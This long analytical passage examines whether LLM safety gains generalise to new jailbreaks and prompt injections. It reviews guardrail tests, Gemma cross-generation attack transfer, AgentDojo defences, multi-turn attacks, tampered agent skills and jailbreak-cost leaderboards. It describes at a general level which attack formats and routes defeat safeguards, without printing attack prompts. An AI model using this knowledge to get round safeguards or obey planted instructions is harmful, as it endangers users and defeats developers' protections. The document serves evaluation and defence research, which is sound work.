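Running the older model again on the 480 prompts removes this illusion, because the older model will now also fail on about 19.5% of them. Real improvements will still be visible. If the newer model were half as likely as the older one to fail on each prompt, it would fail on about 9.8% of the test.

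A fresh run doesn't help when failures are systematic. Suppose each model always fails on its own 480 prompts and never on the rest, and the two groups overlap only by chance. The older model will fail on 100% of the new test however often the developer runs it. The newer model will fail on about 4.8%, because the test contains few of the prompts it fails on. A test built from the newer model's failures would make the older one look safer by the same margin. Real models probably fall in between, since some failures are random and models with similar training share many of the others.

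The developer could avoid this bias by running both models on the full pool, or by selecting prompts using models outside the comparison. A test from another laboratory would also help, as long as its prompts weren't chosen because one of the two models failed on them.

OpenAI's published tables don't contain the simple version of this error. The older models' scores, such as 80.8% for GPT-5.1 on hate, come from a run on the finished set. They would be 0% if the company had counted the failures it used to choose the prompts. GPT-5.1 and its successors also came out after the company introduced the set, so the selection shouldn't favour one of these models much over another, unless OpenAI has since added prompts on which one of them failed. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is more open to systematic bias, since GPT-4o may have been one of the models whose failures shaped the set. GPT-5's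 mixed results against GPT-4o suggest that any advantage was small.

The selection effect is easier to see in one of the jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write a fixed list of attacks that would get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these attacks than Astra did, which OpenAI says is "expected" because of how it made the list. Half of the attacks came from a model that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data. This guards against overfitting but doesn't remove the selection effect, because those attacks were also written to get past earlier models. The test with simulated attackers is fairer because the attackers adapt to each model's answers during the conversation. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, which is stronger evidence of a real gain than its lead on the fixed list.

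## Do gains carry over to attacks the developer did not prepare for?

When a developer trains a model against known attacks and its score improves, the three camps disagree about how much of the gain will carry over to new attacks. Security researchers expect most of it to vanish once the attacker adapts. Those who think the tests measure the wrong thing expect it to vanish sooner, once the requests look different. AI companies expect a good part of it to last. Experiments can help settle this, but a new attack usually differs from the old ones in several ways at once, so interpreting the results depends heavily on the details of each study.

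### Guardrails on newly written prompts

Guardrails are convenient for studying overfitting because they only have to label a prompt as harmful or harmless. Developers usually report their scores on public test sets. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger version of the filter an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English sets. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The filter has a strict mode that blocks borderline prompts and a loose mode that allows them, and the average uses whichever mode did better on each set. In strict mode alone, the average would have been 86.2. Anyone who installs the filter has to choose a mode without knowing which will work better on the prompts it receives.

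Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 that he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

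These figures need correcting because the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. According to the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allows nearly everything will therefore score far higher on the public set. The last two columns below estimate accuracy on the harmful prompts alone, assuming that each guardrail did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

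| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

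After adjusting for the mix of prompts, Llama Guard's drop shrinks from 26 points to about 3, so nearly all of it came from that mix. The same adjustment makes Qwen3Guard's drop slightly larger than reported. Granite Guardian 3.2 performs similarly on both sets, but not much better than chance. It catches about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly blocks a third of the harmless ones.

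It is unclear whether overfitting caused Qwen3Guard's drop. Young says he can't prove that it had trained on the public prompts, and his own prompts were also different in kind. Many of them present a request as part of someone's job or research, whereas the public ones are often blunt. One of his examples asks what security measures protect against social engineering, which a filter could reasonably allow. The choice between strict and loose mode would also matter most for borderline prompts like these.

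Some of the public prompts were also hard. On average, the guardrails mislabelled 57% of the prompts in one public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, compared with 9% to 28% in the categories of JailbreakBench, another public set. The kind of prompt therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it was public. The best sign of overfitting is that Qwen3Guard beats Granite Guardian 3.3 on the harmful public prompts but loses to it by about 14 points on the new ones, a gap that chance would not easily explain with 135 prompts. Even so, Qwen3Guard might just be better at recognising blunt requests and worse at recognising polite ones.

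*GuardNet* (2026) tested a detector from the company Protect AI. The detector got a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but zero on JailbreakBench prompts published after its release. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector's purpose is probably a better explanation. Protect AI built it to find prompt injections (planted instructions), while JailbreakBench consists of ordinary harmful requests and matching harmless ones. A detector built for prompt injections may not flag a plainly worded request for malware.

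### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless material such as business emails. He trained simple classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads each prompt.

Fomin trained a classifier to rate how dangerous prompts are, then tested it on new prompts from the same datasets. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen malicious prompt as more dangerous than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.996 or 0.997, depending on how he split the data. He then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on the omitted dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the classifier ranked about 9% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%. With three other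 language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

This result separates overfitting to individual prompts from distribution shift, which Young's study combines in a single shortfall. The classifier made almost no errors on new prompts from a familiar source, so it had overfit very little to individual prompts. Its performance fell when the source changed, which is distribution shift. However, some datasets, such as AdvBench, are highly repetitive, so an unseen prompt may be a near-copy of one the classifier trained on.

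The loss was uneven. A classifier that had never trained on HarmBench caught 43% of its requests at the standard threshold, while one that had never trained on AdvBench caught 91% of AdvBench requests. Unfamiliar data also caused more false alarms. A classifier trained on some emails from the public Enron archive wrongly flagged about 1% of the others, compared with 17% without that training. On one set of prompt injections against agents, the classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 99% and the one based on a small Qwen model caught none, although both had scored almost perfectly in the standard test.

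Fomin suspected that the classifiers were learning to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the 17 sets in his results are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A separate program identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. But when he removed the 14 features that looked most like such shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the loss. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

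Nobody was adapting an attack to these classifiers, so Fomin's figures don't measure that part of the shortfall. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured it for a filter by changing only the attacker. They protected a small chatbot from 2023 with a guard model and attacked it with two automated methods, both aimed at the defended system. The first method, which recombined stock sentences, succeeded on 74% of 100 requests without the guard and 3% with it. The second, which used a language model to rewrite its own prompts, succeeded on 19% with the guard, using a thirtieth of the first method's search budget. The guard helped considerably against both methods, but a developer who had tried only the first would have underestimated the risk sixfold, even though that attack was adaptive. Current chatbots are much harder to attack than this one, so these percentages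 don't apply to them.

### Four generations of Gemma

Chat models provide some of the best evidence that safety gains can be real. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search started from 400 HarmBench requests and kept a varied collection of jailbreaks, replacing each one whenever it found a more successful version. Mitra ran the search three times against each model with the same settings, then tested every collection on the other three models.

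| Model | ASR of attacks developed against it | ASR of attacks developed against the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 59.4% | about 49–52% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 45.5% | |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 68.7% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 33.9% | 14–18% |

A new search for attacks did only half as well against Gemma 4 as against Gemma 3. If Google had only blocked particular old attacks, the search should have done about as well against Gemma 4 as against its predecessors. The replayed attacks also did much worse on Gemma 4 than on Gemma 3, whichever generation they came from. Mitra concludes that Gemma 4's gains go beyond the attacks developed against earlier models, and I see no simpler explanation for the two results.

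On attacks replayed from other generations, Gemma 3 looked slightly safer than Gemma 1, with an ASR of about 45% compared with 50%. On attacks developed against each model, Gemma 3 did worse, with an ASR of 68.7% compared with 59.4%. A developer who had tested Gemma 3 only on the replayed attacks could have mistakenly reported modest progress since Gemma 1.

Mitra reports that the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is statistically significant but the larger fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is not. On the published averages and spreads, the fall is about ten standard errors and the rise about four, so this discrepancy is more likely due to the test he used, which had only three runs per model. His baseline of plain HarmBench requests, with no search, showed the same pattern, and the search added only 7 to 14 points. This contradicts his claim that static benchmarks would miss the setback in Gemma 3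 entirely.

If the search added at most 14 points, plain requests must have succeeded against Gemma 4 at least 20% of the time, more often than the replayed attacks did. The old disguises may have made Gemma 4 more likely to refuse, so part of its resistance to them could come from recognising a familiar style of attack. The requests in each collection also differed, which could explain some of the gap. Although the search produced new attacks, the HarmBench requests behind them had been public since early 2024, so Google could have trained on them.

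A bigger problem is that the judge was unreliable at identifying harm. Mitra used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and checked it against the 70B version on 52 responses. The two agreed 96% of the time on whether Gemma had refused, but their agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small model classified every copyright response in the sample as harmful, while the large one classified half of them as harmful. The small model also guided the search for attacks, so the search would tend to keep any attack that fooled it. The overall ranking of the models probably still holds, since refusals account for much of it, but the rates for particular subjects are unreliable.

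Some of those rates also varied widely between runs of the search. For cybercrime requests to Gemma 4, the three runs ended with success rates of 3%, 50% and 92%, so a team that ran the search only once could have published any of these.

### One message or several

Changing the format of an attack can matter as much as changing its content. In May 2026 the networking and security company Cisco compared 15 closed models from five developers, using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with multi-message attacks. The rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models. For more than half of the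 models, the rate differed by at least 15 points between the two formats.

Amazon's three Nova models moved the other way. Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high ASR with single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send one message and stop, so being able to continue can't make his best attack weaker. The conversational attacks must therefore have been a different test rather than a stronger version of the single-prompt test.

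The gaps Cisco reported combine the effects of adapting, having several tries, and using a different collection of attacks, so they don't measure how much an attacker gains by adapting alone. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security that single-prompt scores show how models perform "in scenarios that attackers don't use". The Nova results suggest otherwise, since anyone attacking those models would have done better with single prompts.

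The comparison does show that a good score in one format does not reliably predict the score in the other. Settings can also change scores a lot. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of attacks in conversations, from 88%, so someone who uses the model without reasoning can't rely on a score measured with reasoning on.

### Resisting an attack or declining to answer

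Models can also score almost perfectly on a static test while other attacks still work. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) first tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added the newer Fable 5.1. He used 7,826 harmful requests and several kinds of automated attack. Some disguised the request in a fixed way, some reworded it once to be more persuasive, and others tried several wordings and developed the promising ones. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models called the response harmful.

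| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| ASR, one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| ASR, automated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewording and search attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| ASR among answered attempts, search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

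Part of the gap between fixed disguises and search comes from how attempts were counted. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each one as an attempt, but counted a whole search, with its many wordings, as a single attempt. If we count by request instead, the disguises could have worked on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8. That is still far below the 8.5% for search, but the difference is closer to eightfold than fiftyfold.

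About half of the successful searches against Fable 5 worked in the first round, when the attacker had no earlier answers to learn from. These successes look more like the result of distribution shift than of adaptation to the defence. They fit Golchin and Wetter's finding that one indirect rewording was often enough.

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against the search, but it gave no answer to 44% of the rewording and search attempts. Among attempts that got an answer, the two models were almost equally easy to break. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against the search comes largely from not answering. That still protects against attacks, but the study didn't include harmless requests, so it can't show how often Fable 5 would refuse those too. The comparison among answered attempts is also limited because it covers only the requests each model answered, and the ones Fable 5 answered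 may have been unusually easy to disguise.

Against the single rewording, Fable 5 kept its advantage among answered attempts, so something besides not answering was protecting it. Fable 5.1 then did much worse than either older model. However, Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 and hasn't repeated the test on Fable 5 with that attacker. He thinks the direction of the change is reliable but its size is not. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is even less reliable, because Opus 4.8 came out less safe when he counted responses that only one or two judges called harmful.

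### Agents that already resist the old attack

It is hard to measure how well a defence protects an agent when the underlying model has already learned to ignore the benchmark's standard attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) added an automated attacker to AgentDojo and used it to test ten defences against prompt injection. AgentDojo's usual fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. Any defence added to that agent would therefore have an attack success rate near zero, even if it did nothing, and could lower the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

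The automated attacker uses a language model to revise its most promising attempts, as one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers did. Its only feedback is whether each planted instruction worked, and it writes just six new ones for each goal. Each instruction has to work on agents doing different tasks, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had asked for.

On GPT-4o mini, which is easier to attack, the attack success rate with the PIGuard filter rose from 0% under the fixed attack to 28.0% under the automated one. The rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% with Protect AI's filter and from 12.6% to 33.4% with a third filter, DataFilter. Protect AI's filter therefore replaced PIGuard as the one with the lowest rate. All three still helped, since the automated attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence.

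These figures depend on the model and the attack as well as the defence. The automated attack succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini but only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a much larger search. The automated attack also did worse than the fixed one against some weak defences because Ma and colleagues required it to produce something new, whereas a real attacker would simply have used the fixed attack.

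Some defences did keep most of their advantage. These limit what the agent may do rather than trying to recognise attacks. One of them, DRIFT, works out which actions the user's request calls for and restricts the agent to those. The attack success rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini. Two others, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from, so that text from a stranger's email can't determine where money is sent. Rewording an instruction doesn't change its origin, and Ma and colleagues argue that such defences are immune to rewording as long as their rules are right. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

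The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all relied on recognising attacks in some way. Gains seem to carry over better when a defence doesn't depend on what an attack looks like, but such defences make the agent less useful. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, to protect it from an attack that almost never worked.

An attack's success can also depend on how much detail the user gives. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks this way. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the automated attack succeeded on 17.3% of tasks where the user gave all the details, such as a new address to enter, and on 54.2% of those where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. A planted instruction in such a document can look like part of the task. A benchmark full of precise requests would therefore make a filter look safer than it is for people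 who leave the details to the agent.

### Why 50% of 40 cases isn't 50%

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentDojo, comparing the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON.

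The paper by He and colleagues subtracts one rate from the other to report a static-to-adaptive gap of 20.1 points, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. The researchers chose those 40 because they were vulnerable, and made a new selection for each model.

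Suppose an adaptive attack succeeds in 20 of the 40 vulnerable cases, or 50%. Its success rate on the full set of 420 cases would be 4.8% if it failed in all of the other 380, and 95% if it succeeded in all of them. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since the other cases were presumably harder to attack. A defence could therefore have an attack success rate of 5% under fixed attacks on the full set and 50% under adaptive attacks on the vulnerable cases, even if the attacker gained nothing by adapting.

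The remedy is to run the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases and compare the two success rates there. The comparison would still be rough, because 20 successes out of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. It could also be biased if the researchers chose the cases based on which fixed attacks had succeeded, for the same reason that a test built from an old model's failures unfairly favors the new one.

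The 40 cases are more useful for comparing defences under the same attacks. RETA, a defence developed by He and colleagues, was trained to check whether each action follows from the user's request, against a simulated attacker rewarded for variety as well as success. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. The average success rates on two models were 2.9% and 3.8%, or 7 and 9 successes out of 240 attempts (40 cases per attack). Attack success rates against other defences reached 50% on cases selected in the same way, so this is decent evidence that training on varied attacks protects against attacks not used in training. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than RETA's developers had chosen the six attacks.

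### New categories and new ways in

A developer or buyer often has to choose between systems before knowing what attackers will ask for. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how well a choice based on test scores carries over to other kinds of requests, using published results for 44 models on 393 HarmBench requests in seven categories. They picked the model with the lowest rate of harmful responses in some categories and then checked its rate in the rest.

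The model chosen by score gave harmful responses to about 11% of requests in the new categories, compared with about 34% for a model picked at random. In each group of new categories, at least one model gave no harmful responses, so choosing by score achieved roughly two thirds of the possible reduction. When the requests were new but the categories were familiar, the chosen model was only about 3 points worse than the best one. The scores were therefore a good guide even to subjects they hadn't covered, though less reliable than for familiar categories.

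The size of the loss depends on the judge. Bhatti and Vaddina counted a response as harmful if either of two judges said so. With one of those judges alone, the loss from choosing by score in new categories fell from 11 points to about 1. The copyright category also had a large influence on the results. And no attacker in the study adapted to the model the buyer had chosen.

Changing the route of the attack seems to matter more than changing its subject. On AgentDojo, the safest model in Bhatti and Vaddina's data carried out the attacker's goal in one of 478 cases (0.2%). In another set of tests, the attacker had tampered with a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The safest model in those tests did what the attacker wanted 26% of the time. A developer who concluded from AgentDojo that prompt injection was nearly solved would have missed the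 risk from tampered skills.

Bhatti and Vaddina warn against reading the two figures as a controlled comparison. The models, attacks and test designs all differed, and the skill tests covered only attempts to steal data, mostly in one domain. In a smaller test, none of 140 handwritten attacks through a web browser worked on two leading models. The developers may have prepared well for web pages and not for skills, or the browser attacks may have been weak. An agent is also supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, so a planted instruction would be harder to reject there than on a web page, however much the developer had trained the agent.

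### What would settle the question

None of these studies compares an old and a new model on everything that matters. A decisive one would test both on the original prompts, on fresh prompts of the same kind, and on fresh prompts with an adaptive attack that has the same budget against each model. It would also include a reference model released before either set of prompts existed, which can't have trained on them. Here is a constructed example:

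| ASR | Reference model | Old model | New model | Gain from old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, fixed attack | 30% | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Fresh prompts, fixed attack | 30% | 11% | 6% | 5 points |
| Fresh prompts, adaptive attack | 80% | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The reference model does equally well on both sets of prompts, which suggests that they are equally hard. If its ASR had risen to 40% on the fresh prompts, harder prompts could have caused part of the new model's rise from 1% to 6%, as they may have done for Qwen3Guard. Here, 4 of the 9 points gained on the original prompts were overfitting, and the rest would barely hinder an attacker who adapts. If the new model's ASR in the last row had been 30%, the results would have favored the AI companies' argument.

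The attack budget has to include everything that makes an attack stronger: the number of tries, the model that writes the attacks, and the information the attacker gets back. Otherwise a newer attacker can make a newer model look worse, as may have happened with Fable 5.1. The attacker should also be allowed to use the old list of fixed attacks, so that a poor search for new ones can't make a system look safer than it did against that list.

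Testers should run each search several times because results can vary. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the same undefended chatbot, success on individual requests had a correlation of only 0.62 between the two runs. Testers should also measure how often each model refuses harmless requests.

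## How strong an attacker should a safety test assume?

Testers who give every system the same attack budget must still decide how large it should be. Nasr and colleagues set almost no limit, whereas other researchers try to estimate how many attempts, or how much time or money, a realistic attacker would need.

One reason to assume a very strong attacker is that only one person has to find a jailbreak. That person can post it online, and others can use it until the developer blocks it. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes public contests run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked 50 AI agents from 10 developers. Only about one chat in 25 led to a violation, but people eventually broke every agent, and 15–50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

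This standard doesn't help in choosing between systems, because almost every system fails it. Gray Swan later had 464 people make over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) also argues that the usual result, a success rate after some number of queries, leaves out how much compute the attack used.

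How much the cost of an attack matters depends on the harm. A thief who plants instructions in emails will stop if the attacks cost more than they bring in. A government that wants help with a weapon won't be deterred by a $14,000 cost, and it may need to succeed only once.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to model a persistent attacker is to count attempts. If attempts are independent, an attack that works with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of working at least once in k attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 attempts.

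Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the difference can be large. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, with strong prompt injections. The second column below shows the results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other columns are calculations under three assumptions.

| Attempts | Measured | Every attempt independent | 37% of cases never break, the rest break 7.5% of the time | 41% of cases break 0.1% of the time, the rest 7.9% |
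|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

The simple formula does fairly well at 10 attempts and badly at 100. Some cases are much harder to break than others, and the ones still unbroken after many attempts are mostly the hard ones. So putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates how many cases a repeated attack will break.

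The last two columns both fit the measurements but predict very different results for 1,000 attempts. A developer who stops testing at 100 can't tell whether the remaining cases are safe or just need more attempts to break.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because his later attempts are stronger than his first. He may also not care which user he robs. If he tries a new injection on each of 200 randomly chosen users, he doesn't spend all his attempts on one hard case, and the 87% figure is about right.

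A single figure for many attempts is therefore hard to convert into a rate for one attempt. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), citing the International AI Safety Report, says that prompt injections succeed about half the time when the attacker gets ten attempts. The formula would give a rate of 6.7% for one attempt, but if some targets are harder than others, the average rate must be higher. Testers could avoid this guesswork by publishing success rates for several different attempt limits.

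### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

An attacker who wants help with a long project needs more than a single answer obtained by luck. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because companies often block well-known prompts. Software combined these techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500. The researchers tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

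Each domain had 72 requests. Half were openly harmful, and the other half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a bad intention. The second half partly answers Golchin and Wetter's complaint that test requests contain too much alarming language. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. The remaining attacks had to pass a second round before the researchers ran them on the full set.

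| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an expert would need to try far fewer combinations than the random search that the $58 figure is based on. But that figure covers only the fees for using the model, and it applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone starting from nothing would also have to build the tools or learn what works.

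The dollar figures also depend heavily on the method of calculation, which changes the estimate for cyber requests on Grok about fortyfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the cost as $24, calculated by dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success. This attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the eight-request trial. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions, so the figures are much better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

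The automated judge made it harder for a jailbreak to count as universal. In a check against human labels, it missed 24% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just enough to count as universal. In biology it missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would typically fall short. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because several attacks counted as universal in explosives, where the judge missed 27%. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Grok's biology safeguards probably did improve, since ten of the expert's attacks were universal there on the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

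Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the results on the two strongest models. FAR.AI's staff read 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks on final review.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work, because a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one success. But the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so even at a rate just under 0.3%, about 300,000 of them could work. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have many universal jailbreaks that the search was too small to find.

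The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound based on the same reasoning. It is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok, although prices differ between models. It is better understood as the limit of what this search could measure than as an estimate for any particular model.

The search also left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running them against every request would have cost too much. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, considers the test a minimum that any released model should pass.

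This is why FAR.AI calls its Minimal Standard for Safeguards a floor. Developers have little excuse for a model that fails, because it can be jailbroken with techniques that competing products already withstand. A model that passes has resisted one collection of fixed attacks. This is still useful, since the same collection broke Grok in hundreds of ways, and it means an amateur who recombines published tricks will probably have a hard time. It is much weaker evidence that the model would withstand a skilled team with a week to work on it.

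One case suggests how much results can differ between attackers. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that government experts had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. The model was probably GPT-5.5, which came out in April. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 a few weeks later and found no universal jailbreaks. The results don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI may have strengthened the model in between and the article doesn't make clear whether the experts' jailbreak was universal. But a developer who had seen only FAR.AI's result could easily have thought the model safer than it was.

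### Fifteen attacks or seven hours

Gray Swan measures an attacker's persistence by the number of attacks. In December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks for leading models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Models released for anyone to run generally did worse. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* adds that the 15 attacks all differed and reports 64.7% for another such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

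These rates depend on the number of attacks. If the attacks were independent, the formula would put the success rate of a single attack at about 0.16% for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. That is about a 110-fold gap, compared with 41-fold over 15 attacks. With hundreds of attacks, both models' rates might be near 100%, and the test would no longer distinguish them.

The tracker also covers chemical and biological misuse. Both reports say that safeguards against such misuse weakened under sustained pressure, though neither says by how much. A test that allows only one or two attempts would miss this weakening.

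The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* as 10 minutes and 7 hours. His team had by then found a jailbreak for every system it tested.

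The improvement didn't cover every kind of harm. The experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Davies explains that companies had invested in protecting against only some requests, so a model could look robust in its system card and still quickly produce toxic text for ordinary users. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation, which suggests that the gains came mostly from work on safeguards.

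A 40-fold increase is large, but it comes from comparing only two models. If each time came from a single search, and the experts were equally likely to succeed in any minute they spent on a given model, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. Skilled people probably work more predictably than that, but the result is still better evidence that jailbreaking got harder than it is of the size of the increase.

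The experts' methods also change. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A task that took a person hours may soon take much less human time, even if the safeguards stay the same. The six hours reported in May 2026 are close to the earlier seven, but the newer model may have been harder to break if the team had become faster at finding jailbreaks.

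### When cost becomes the target

Cost and time help distinguish between systems when experts can eventually break all of them, but they don't show how much an attacker gains by succeeding. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how easy it is to find, how easy it is to use, how many kinds of cyberattack it allows, and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The last score matters most, and the forum would set it to zero if existing tools were just as good.

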